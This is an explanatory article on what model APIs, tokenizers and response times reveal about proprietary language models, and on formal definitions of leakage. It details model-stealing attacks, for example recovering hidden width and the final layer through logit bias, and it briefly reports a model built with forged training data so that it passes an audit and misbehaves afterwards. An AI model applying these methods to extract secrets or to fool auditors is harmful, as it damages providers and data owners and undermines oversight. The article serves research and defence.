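# Selective disclosure from model APIs: revealing some properties of a model while protecting others

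## What does it mean to reveal some properties of a model and protect others?

Selective disclosure means letting outsiders learn some facts about a machine learning model while hiding others. It is needed mostly for commercial models, whose owners sell access to them but treat how they were built as a trade secret.

Suppose a company sells access to a language model through an API. It tells customers that the model answers 92% of the questions on a certain test correctly, so that they know how good it is. It keeps secret the model's hidden width, which hints at the model's size and running cost. It also keeps secret what share of the training data came from one customer, a bank that provided its loan records in confidence.

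A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and that determine everything the model computes. Customers never receive the weights. Their software sends a text, the prompt, through an API (application programming interface) and gets back an answer. The model generates the answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the network condenses the text so far into an internal vector h, whose length d is called the hidden width. It then multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product, Wh, is a list of scores called logits, one for each possible next token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated values gives probabilities, and the logarithms of those are the logprobs. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and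 Swayamdipta, 2024) uses round figures of 100,000 vocabulary tokens and a hidden width of 4,096 for a model like the one behind OpenAI's API at the time. The 100,000 logits in such a model depend on only 4,096 numbers, which gives them a structure that can reveal the width.

Let M be the model together with the record of how its owner made it. A property is any computable function of M. The permitted property P is what the provider agrees to reveal, and the restricted property R is what it wants to protect. Either can include several facts. In the example, R(M) is the hidden width and the bank's share, while P(M) is the 92% figure and the model's answer to each prompt a customer sends, since the company sells those answers.

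P needs careful wording. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that scored over 99% on an auditor's dataset but under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Accuracy on a test set is therefore a different property from accuracy on the distribution it came from, and a provider that honestly reports the first may reveal very little about the second.

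The line between P and R can also depend on the audience. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) has an entry for the total number of parameters (weights). The AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, can request that number to at least two significant figures, for example 7.3 × 10¹⁰. National authorities and companies that build products on the model get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. For the computation spent on training, the AI Office can request two significant figures, national authorities get the order of magnitude, and the companies get no figure.

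The adversary is anyone who should not learn R, even a customer who is merely curious. The view is everything the adversary observes, and it is easy to leave things out of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on attaching proofs to individual API answers, lists what a standard API returns besides the visible text: token counts (including the count for hidden reasoning), cache-hit counts and the service tier. It also requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure to produce it be independent of the secrets. Failures matter because, in earlier designs, an honest provider sometimes could not complete a proof, and whether it could depended on values inside the model. After enough queries, the failures alone gave an observer usable information about those values.

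### Answers, proofs and copies

Most commercial providers disclose by answering queries. An adversary then sees its own prompts, the answers, any logprobs that come with them, refusals, error messages and the time each reply took. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial APIs now return only one logprob, for the token the model produced, and no longer let users raise or lower chosen logits. The study still estimates hidden widths through such an interface. The text of the answers can also reveal properties of the training data. One attack in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) starts from the intuition that a fine-tuned model's output has roughly the same make-up as its training data.

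A provider that answers queries can still limit how many it answers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, describe an attacker's knowledge as a set of oracles it may consult. They attach a count of remaining queries to each oracle that answers queries, but not to the one that provides the weights. A cap on queries can be a real obstacle, since the method of Ellis and colleagues needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. But a cap per customer is less effective if customers share what they learn, and Finlayson and colleagues note that one client could do the expensive groundwork for their method once and share it with any number of others.

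A model's owner can prove a specific fact about the model without revealing the model itself. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an auditor wants to check whether an insurer's model for approving claims is accurate on a dataset the auditor chooses, but the insurer does not want to show the model. The insurer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model reaches the required accuracy and reveals nothing else. The auditor sees only the statement being proved, the commitment, the messages of the proof, and whether the result is a pass or a fail.

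The statement being proved can itself reveal properties of the model. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), the prover shows that C(w) = 1, where w is secret and C, the computation that checks it, is public. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for language models, the provider commits to the weights but discloses the architecture, which normally includes the width. Our company could back its 92% with such a proof and keep every weight secret, but still reveal half of R in the statement. Song aims to hide depth and width too, though for ordinary dense models the public profile still determines their rough dimensions.

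A provider doesn't need to limit how often a proof is checked. The proof answers one question that the provider chose, and checking it again or passing it on reveals nothing new about the model. The number of questions matters when auditors can choose them. In ZkAudit, a scheme described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider commits once to its training data and weights, and auditors can later request the value of any function of them, with a proof that the value is correct. A provider that wants to keep some properties private would have to limit these requests, much as an API limits prompts.

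A provider that hands over a copy of its model can no longer count or limit queries. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace run by Databricks, a data and AI company, where customers pay for models and either download them or query them through an API. A download exposes every weight and the architecture, including the width. The bank's share does not appear in the file, but it influenced the weights. An adversary can train its own models on datasets with various shares, fit a classifier that predicts the share from the weights, and apply it to the copy. It can also run the copy as often as its hardware allows. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals as little as possible beyond its answers, might hide the weights but would not restore the limit on queries.

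### Nothing beyond P, and nothing about R

"Protecting R" can mean two things, and people often confuse them. A provider may aim to reveal nothing beyond P, so that the adversary can work out nothing from the view that it couldn't have worked out from P alone. Or the provider may aim to reveal nothing about R, as the bank does, so that the adversary knows no more about R after seeing the view than it did before. Cryptographic protocols usually offer the first kind of protection. For example, *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs, as leaking "nothing beyond the output".

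Suppose the company is also allowed to state how well its model answers questions about loans. An outsider thinks the bank's share of the training data is equally likely to be large or small. From experience with similar models, the outsider expects 80% of models with a large share and 20% of models with a small share to score above 90% on loan questions. The company then uses a flawless zero-knowledge proof to show that its model scores above 90%, which raises the outsider's probability that the share is large from 50% to 80%. The proof reveals nothing beyond P, but P and R are correlated, so learning P gives the outsider evidence about R however good the proof is.

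Correlations like this exist among real properties. Finlayson and colleagues observe that most known transformer models (the standard design for language models) with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. A company that learns from the EU's form that a model has between 5 and 15 billion parameters can therefore make a decent guess at its width, unless the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token and the total can be far larger. The range is linked even more closely to the exact parameter count, because the count determines the range. Anyone who did not already know the range therefore learns something about the count from it, however carefully the provider delivers it.

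The same gap appears when the secret belongs to the user of a model. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) concerns a client with private documents that wants help from a large cloud model. Under its protocol, the cloud provider learns nothing about the documents beyond what the text approved for sending and the final answer reveal, so if the final answer quotes a contract, the provider can read the quotation.

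If P gives the adversary no information about R, then revealing nothing beyond P protects R. But an API can also protect R while revealing more than P. For example, if an API accidentally discloses how many layers the model has, and that number is unrelated to the bank's share, the bank's share is still protected.

### What the adversary can compute

A definition of either aim must say what the adversary may do with the view. The weakest adversary runs only simple statistical tests, such as comparing averages or looking for correlations. Withstanding these tests is weak evidence of protection. Luck and colleagues forged training data so that a model would pass an audit and misbehave afterwards, and Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, did not detect the difference between the forged data and the audit data. In that experiment the auditor ran the weak test, but an outsider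 who looks for R with a t-test and finds nothing might likewise succeed with a better test. Defences tuned against one particular attack have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues fault existing defences of this type for assuming that the attacker never adapts to the model it is attacking.

An efficient adversary can run any algorithm that finishes in feasible time. Theorists take this to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such an adversary can train its own neural networks on the view. Much of cryptography guards only against efficient adversaries. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also use efficient computation to rank what attackers know. They rank holding the weights above seeing the answers, because an efficient algorithm can compute any answer from the weights.

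An unbounded adversary may compute any function of the view, however long it takes. It could go through every possible setting of the weights, discard those that would not have produced the answers it saw, and look at what the remaining settings have in common. Ordinary encryption with a short key fails against such an adversary, because it can try every key. Secret sharing, which Duddu and colleagues use, still works. It splits a secret number x into two random-looking shares that add up to x modulo some Q. Suppose Q = 10 and one share is 3. If the secret is 7, the other share is 4; if the secret is 2, the other share is 9. Every possible secret fits the known share equally well, each with exactly one value of the missing share, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

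A guarantee against adversaries with unbounded computation also covers weaker ones, since an unbounded adversary could run anything they run. But even an unbounded adversary can have limited access to the model. If the company has answered ten prompts, the adversary has only those ten answers to work with.

### Who wants disclosure and who wants protection

Customers want to know that they get what they pay for. Song lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as routing requests to a smaller model when demand is high or cutting the context short. Auditors and regulators want evidence that a model meets a standard. Researchers want to know how companies build these systems, and companies may be disclosing less about this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training data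 and training computation were among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall may come from the new indicators and newly rated companies in that edition.

Providers want to keep competitors from copying their designs. Owners of training data can have more at stake than the provider. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank's loan default rate, which an attacker may infer from a model trained on the bank's records. If the rate is high and becomes public, depositors could panic. European law tries to balance disclosure and secrecy. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to publish a summary of their training content and to inform companies that build on their models, though the duty to inform those companies is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

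Information that one of these parties considers a leak is often useful to another for auditing. Finlayson and colleagues call the leak they found a feature, because the structure in a model's logits works as a fingerprint. A customer can use it to detect that a provider has changed the model unannounced, and the maker of an open model can use it to catch someone reselling the model in breach of its licence. Duddu and colleagues repurpose the attack that infers the makeup of the training data from a model's weights. A regulator or buyer can use it to check, for example, whether women make up the required proportion of the records. The attack relies on a classifier that makes mistakes, so they add a slower cryptographic check for use in disputed cases and spot checks.

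Defences can also be used well or badly. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, adjust a finished model so that its outputs suggest a chosen ratio in the training data instead of the true one. That would protect the bank in our example, but it would also let a provider mislead a regulator who estimates the make-up of the training data from the model's outputs.

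## What do ordinary APIs and published model files reveal unintentionally?

An API that returns scores with each answer can reveal the model's hidden width d, even if the provider never publishes it. Each logit vector is Wh, the output matrix W times a hidden state h with d entries. Since d is far smaller than the vocabulary, the logit vectors all lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out d.

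### How outputs reveal the hidden width

A toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the matching entries of the token's row and the hidden vector, then adds the products. For the third prompt, the fourth token's logit is 1 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −1.

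| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| Third | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The third list of logits is twice the first plus three times the second. Any other prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because a hidden vector (a, b) always produces a times the first list plus b times the second. An outsider who collected a thousand lists from this model would find no exceptions, and would conclude that the width is 2 without having seen W or any hidden vector.

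In a real model the lists are far longer, but at most d of them (the hidden width) are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. All the outputs therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove this limit in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, equals d as long as the hidden vectors vary in all d directions and no column of W is a combination of the others. Large models nearly always meet both conditions. GPT-2 Small, an early open model, has a nominal width of 768 but a rank of about 757, because it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

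APIs usually return logprobs instead of logits, but this makes little difference. The logprobs for a prompt are its logits minus the same number for every token, so subtracting each list's average cancels that number. The three lists in the table become (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25), (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25) and (−0.25, 0.75, 2.75, −3.25), and the third is still twice the first plus three times the second.

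Rounding is a bigger problem, because computers store the scores with limited precision, so no real output is an exact combination of the others. Researchers get around this by computing singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along a set of perpendicular directions. The first d values are sizeable and the rest are close to zero. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of sizeable values rose with each new output until it levelled off at 2,048. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested, all except GPT-2 Small. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes a toy model of width 64 in which rounding was the only disturbance, and the singular values fell by a factor of about 10¹⁴ at the 64th.

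### The attacks of 2024

Carlini and colleagues also tried the method on five commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. At the time, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias, for example to block unwanted words. A user could raise a token's logit enough to bring it into the top five, then correct for the known increase to recover its original score. Users could therefore still obtain the scores of all tokens through the restricted API.

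| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. For under $20 in total, the researchers also extracted the whole final layer of ada and babbage, the matrix W, except for a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from any output. The recovered entries differed from the true ones by less than 0.001 on average.

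The attack reaches only this layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to deeper layers, where the computation is no longer a single multiplication. They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. They considered the width more informative because it gives a clue to the model's size.

Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the leak in the 2024 study of logits already mentioned. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the width was 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that a few hundred corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. For instance, if 504 outputs were faulty, a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

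The upper limit of about 4,650 is better supported than the guess of 4,096. Faulty outputs can only add to the count, so the true width is unlikely to be above that limit. The guess depends on the width being a power of two, but many models have widths that aren't, including babbage-002 (1,536) and some of the open LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656).

### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs in response to the attack, but say only that the changes resemble the defences they had proposed. The simplest defence was to remove the logit bias. A milder one was to replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, so that customers could still block words but not promote them. Another was to forbid using the logit bias and logprobs in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They also considered adding noise to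 the scores, or adding extra width to the final layer as a decoy.

One of their proposals could itself have leaked the model's width, d. A provider might limit how many biased queries a customer can make for any one prompt, so that nobody collects enough scores to determine d. But if the provider sets the limit just below the number needed to find a width of d, anyone who reaches the limit can infer d from it. The provider therefore has to choose the limit without regard to d.

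Restricting logprobs alone mostly makes it more expensive to extract information about a model. A user who can set a logit bias can still raise a token's score until it just becomes the top choice, and the size of the increase reveals the original gap between that token and the top one. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output subspace would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. They thought OpenAI was relying on that difference. Removing the logit bias seemed safer, and in 2024 they knew of no method that could recover full outputs without it. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated model widths without it, though at great cost.

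Recent accounts disagree about what APIs return. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025) that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. Ellis and colleagues (2026) reported that most commercial APIs return a single logprob. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues wrote in *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study from Apple, that many frontier APIs expose the top 20 logits.

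Finding the hidden width d depends more on whether customers can choose which tokens' scores they see. The rank argument needs scores for more than d tokens, and they must be the same tokens on every prompt. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is far too short, and the tokens on it change from prompt to prompt.

### Outputs as a signature

The structure that reveals the width also makes a model's logits work as a fingerprint. In the toy model, the third logit always equals the first plus the second, and the fourth equals the first minus the second. The list (2, 3, 5, 0) breaks the second rule, so the toy model can't have produced it. Logits from a model with a different W would follow different rules.

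Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on checkpoints of Pythia-70m, copies of the model saved at successive points in its training. An output from one checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint's subspace, not even those of the checkpoints saved immediately before and after it. A customer can use the subspace to detect that a provider has changed its model and to tell what kind of change it was. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained all of it.

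Anyone who has worked out these two rules can easily forge an output that satisfies both, such as (5, 1, 6, 4). The 2025 study by Finlayson and colleagues uses a stricter rule, which comes from normalisation. Just before the final multiplication, nearly all current language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, then usually stretch each coordinate by a learned factor. Vectors of a fixed length lie on a sphere, and stretching them and multiplying by W turns that sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse.

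Suppose the toy model rescales every hidden vector to length 1 and then doubles its first coordinate. The first two logits, z₁ and z₂, must satisfy (z₁/2)² + z₂² = 1. The list (1.2, 0.8, 2, 0.4) passes, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The forged list (5, 1, 6, 4) gives 6.25 + 1 = 7.25 and fails, although it satisfies both earlier rules.

A test of whether the ellipse could tell real models apart used outputs from open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and Olmo 2 7B. Each model's outputs were first adjusted to fit the other models' subspaces, which amounts to forging the easy rules. The model that had produced an output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even when the comparison was between Olmo 2 and its second-to-last checkpoint. The scores for a single token are enough for the check, and the checker doesn't need the prompt.

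Extracting the ellipse through an API is much harder than finding the width. It takes five points to determine an ellipse in a plane and d(d + 3)/2 points in d dimensions, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Collecting each output also takes many queries. Finlayson and colleagues used OpenAI's September 2025 prices to estimate the cost of extraction.

| Model | Hidden width | Outputs needed | Cost |
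|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if priced like gpt-4-turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The adversary would then have to fit an ellipse to all those points, and doubling the model's width multiplies the computing time by about 64. The researchers accurately recovered the ellipse of a one-million-parameter model of width 64. From timings at up to 256 dimensions, they extrapolated that fitting the ellipse of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warn that this is a rough guess.

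A forger needs new logprobs that lie on the ellipse, and the only known way to produce them is to fit the ellipse first. Nobody has proved that no easier way exists. An adversary with unlimited computing power could fit the ellipse. The protection is also weaker than in ordinary cryptography because the work of fitting it grows only as a power of the model's width.

The signature can help someone check which model an API serves if the API returns logprobs. Anyone can calculate an open model's ellipse from its published weights. For a closed model, the checker must get the ellipse from the provider, which also reveals the hidden width and essentially the whole final layer. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could test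 the recorded logprobs against the provider's ellipse.

The third party would have to be trustworthy, since anyone who has the ellipse can forge outputs that lie on it. A customer could also cheat without the ellipse, by saving genuine outputs from different conversations and splicing them into an answer the model never gave. Altering the logprobs or slightly fine-tuning the model will erase or change the signature, so a failed check doesn't prove that the API is serving an unrelated model.

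### What response times reveal

Carlini and colleagues assumed that an adversary learns nothing from how long a reply takes. This is often false for real APIs, partly because of prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them for a later prompt that begins with the same text, so the later reply starts sooner.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters and compared the timing of 250 replies to prompts that might be in the cache with 250 replies to prompts that could not be. They detected caching at eight providers, using a threshold with about a one in 100 million chance of a false alarm. At seven of these, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could potentially learn that another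 had sent a particular prompt.

The audit also revealed something about a model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embedding models come in two main designs. A decoder processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the stored results for the start of a prompt stay valid whatever comes after. An encoder processes each token using all the others, so a new ending makes the stored results useless.

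Gu and colleagues kept the first 95% of an earlier prompt and changed the rest. text-embedding-3-small still replied faster than it did to new prompts. The embeddings changed with the new ending, so the API wasn't just repeating a stored answer. If the model is a transformer, it must be a decoder, because only a decoder can reuse its work on the start of a prompt when the ending changes. OpenAI had not published that the model was a decoder. The same test would reveal little about chat models, since virtually all of them are decoders.

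When the researchers sent the same prompt again, the faster replies also contained slightly different embeddings, with each coordinate differing by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. They suspect the provider stored its cached results at lower precision.

The researchers reported the problem to the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. This protects customers from one another, but it doesn't hide the architecture, because customers can still run the same test on prompts they have cached themselves. To hide the architecture, a provider would have to switch caching off or delay cached replies until they are as slow as uncached ones. Delaying the replies would still save computing time.

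### What a tokenizer reveals about training data

Companies often publish a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the model secret. This lets customers, who pay by the token, estimate what a query will cost. But developers build a tokenizer from a large sample of text, and its files reveal some information about that text.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. The tokenizer file usually lists these merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair must have been the most common one left after 51 merges, which indicates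 that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

Each merge also limits what the sample's overall mixture can have been. Suppose a tokenizer's sample contained only English and Python, with English making up a share α. In equal amounts of text, pair A occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in Python, while pair B occurs 10 times in English and 25 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged B first, then B was at least as common as A in the mixture:

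10α + 25(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 5(1 − α)

This simplifies to α ≤ 0.5, so English made up at most half the sample. Another merge might show that α is at least 0.4. With thousands of merges, the range becomes very narrow.

Hayase and colleagues count pairs in their own samples of each language or type of text, and sampling error makes some of the inequalities conflict. Their program therefore searches for the mixture that violates them least. For tokenizers they trained themselves on five languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. The method is also less accurate if the comparison text is unlike the original. With ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when they counted pairs in Wikipedia for tokenizers trained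 on general web text.

Applying the method to commercial tokenizers gave estimates of the text used to train them. The training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was an estimated 62.6% code and only 3.2% text in languages other than English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the estimated non-English share was 39.0%. The estimate for the tokenizer of Anthropic's early Claude models was 57.5% code, 38.8% English and 3.7% other languages. Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer for Claude 3.

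These figures describe the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. Books made up an estimated 23.1% of the data for the first LLaMA tokenizer but, according to its developer, Meta, 4.5% of the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture of data.

The bank's share from the earlier example would be hard to find this way. An outsider would need a sample of similar loan records in which to count pairs. And if the company added the bank's records only after finalizing the tokenizer, the tokenizer would contain no trace of them.

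A provider can reduce the leak by publishing a tokenizer's vocabulary without its merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that tokenizers don't need the list to process new text, and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. Omitting the list helps less if token IDs follow the order in which the tokenizer created the tokens, because the IDs then reveal much of the same information.

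Even a vocabulary in random order can help show whether a collection of text was in the tokenizer's training sample. Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to become a token, and it appears 700 times elsewhere in the sample and 400 times in one website's archive. It becomes a token only if the sample includes the archive. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of the procedure, the most revealing tokens are those that are rare in general but frequent in the suspected dataset. The order of the merges, which helps in estimating a mixture of datasets, gives no further help in detecting a single dataset in this model.

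Jain and colleagues' attack trains 8 to 20 tokenizers on known data, with and without the suspected dataset, to estimate how many rare tokens to expect by chance. It was more accurate overall than the strongest earlier method, which used 96 tokenizers. It did not always do better when false accusations had to be very rare, which matters if someone wants to use the result as evidence. They also tested defences against attackers who knew about the defences. Shuffling the merge order did not help. Removing rare tokens weakened the signal, but the affected text then broke into unusually many pieces, which an attacker could also detect. No defence they tried reduced the attack to guesswork at the vocabulary sizes of commercial models.

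The attacks in both this study and the earlier *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) try to detect whole datasets. The earlier study found that larger datasets are easier to detect, and that the tokenizers of OpenAI's recent models and of DeepSeek-R1 contain the kind of distinctive tokens the attacks rely on. For a company whose sources are confidential, revealing that it used a particular dataset is a more serious leak than revealing the overall share of code or French. The attacker needs a copy of the suspected dataset, so its owners are the most likely to succeed.

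A model's vocabulary can reveal something about its training data without any calculation. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The figure for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models was 0.17%. GPT-4, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, had none. OpenAI may have used cleaner data, or there may have been few long Chinese phrases to find because the sample contained so little non-English text.

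Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure the pollution. They used tokenizers trained on public data to work out how a token's ID relates to its frequency. They then estimated from the ID of one GPT-4o token, the name of an adult-film actress, that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledge in their title. Tokens with similar IDs can have quite different frequencies, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to check it.

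### Shared ancestry and released weights

Tokenizer files can also show where a model's components came from. Hayase and colleagues observed that Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, keeping the first 100,000 merges and adding another 27,744, apparently to handle more languages. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models share GPT-4o's vocabulary. But a shared tokenizer doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Meta reused a file that OpenAI had published, and Llama 3's weights may not derive from GPT-3.5 at all.

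Released weights can reveal some differences between the tokenizer's text sample and the model's training text, which the tokenizer alone leaves uncertain. Each token has its own row of weights, and these rows look different for tokens that were rare or absent in the model's training text. Zhang and colleagues cite a tool by Land and Bartolo (2024) that uses this pattern to find under-trained tokens automatically. If a phrase has its own token but that token is under-trained, the phrase was probably common in the tokenizer's sample and rare in the model's training text.

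Closed models show similar signs in their answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat a token exactly, it managed 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated all of them. Later OpenAI models with GPT-4o's vocabulary, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, also failed often. A customer could use the same request to look for evidence that an unnamed model uses GPT-4o's vocabulary, even if the API returns only text.

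## What must a guarantee of no leakage say?

Researchers found the leaks in the previous section one at a time, and providers closed some of them the same way. Closing the known leaks doesn't show that there are no others. A formal guarantee covers everything an adversary could work out from its view, including by methods nobody has thought of yet.

Theorists state such guarantees in four main ways. Simulation and indistinguishability express the aim of revealing nothing beyond P. Pufferfish privacy and bounds on leakage in bits limit how much the adversary learns about R.

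The earlier loan example, reduced to two bits, shows how they differ. R is 1 if the bank's share of the training data is large and 0 if it is small. The outsider considers the two values equally likely. P is 1 if the model scores above 90% on loan questions and 0 if it doesn't. P agrees with R 80% of the time, whichever value R has, and the provider releases only P.

### Simulation

Suppose someone who knows P, but has no access to the model, could forge a record of everything the adversary sees, and nobody could tell the forgery from the real thing. Then the real record gives the adversary nothing it couldn't have got from P, because it could have forged the record itself. The forging algorithm is the simulator. A system meets the definition if there is a simulator S such that, for every model M,

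S(P(M)) ≈ View(M)

The symbol ≈ means "indistinguishable", a requirement that comes in three strengths. Indistinguishability is perfect if both sides have exactly the same probabilities. It is statistical if no test, however long it runs, can tell the two sides apart more than a tiny bit better than guessing. It is computational if this need only hold for efficient tests.

In the loan example, the view is just P, so the simulator matches it exactly by copying its input. P still raises the outsider's chance of guessing R from 50% to 80%.

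An API that returns logits fails the definition if P covers only the text of the answers. Two models of different widths could give the same text, so the simulator would receive the same input for both, yet it would have to produce logits of rank 2,048 for one and 4,096 for the other.

Meng and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving XGBoost Inference*, apply the definition to a real type of model. XGBoost models are collections of decision trees whose scores add up to a prediction. Their system, PPXGBoost, lets a cloud server run an encrypted model on encrypted queries. Methods that hide everything were too slow for practical use, so they listed what the server may learn:

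- the number of trees and the depth of each
- which of the two branches at each fork leads to the smaller value
- which encrypted queries are repeats
- the path each query takes through each tree

This list serves as P. The simulator receives only the list, fills its own trees with random values in the right order, and sends each query down the listed path. Meng and Feigenbaum sketch the proof and leave the details to a longer paper. Even with these concessions, predictions took roughly 1,000 times as long as with the unencrypted model.

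The definition does not limit what a designer may include in P. A system that published every weight would satisfy it if P included the weights, so a reader has to check what P contains as well as the proof. Some definitions of obfuscation use the same idea, with the released code as the view.

### Indistinguishability

Indistinguishability drops the simulator and compares models directly. For any two models M₁ and M₂,

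if P(M₁) = P(M₂), then View(M₁) ≈ View(M₂)

The idea comes from research on information flow, which studies whether a program's public outputs depend on its secret inputs. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, traces it to Goguen and Meseguer, who proposed a condition called noninterference in 1982. As Chong states the condition in *Language-Based Security*, two runs of a program that start with the same public values must end with the same public values, whatever the secrets were.

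Noninterference is too strict for a program that is supposed to reveal something. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) gives the example of a company that may release its average salary but not any one employee's salary. Noninterference forbids releasing the average, because it depends on the secret salaries. Sabelfeld and Myers relaxed the condition in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* to allow deliberate releases, such as the result of a password check. The policy lists the expressions that the program may reveal, or declassify. The program then only has to behave the same on secrets that give those expressions the same values.

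Suppose a company declassifies the average salary of its two employees, who earn $40,000 and $60,000. The program must print the same thing as it would if they earned $30,000 and $70,000. It may therefore print the average, $50,000, but not the higher salary. The employee who earns $40,000 can still use the average to work out that the other earns $60,000. *VERONICA* (2020), a paper on verifying concurrent programs, explains that delimited release in effect assumes the attacker might already know the declassified facts. Delimited release does not protect against what the attacker can infer from them.

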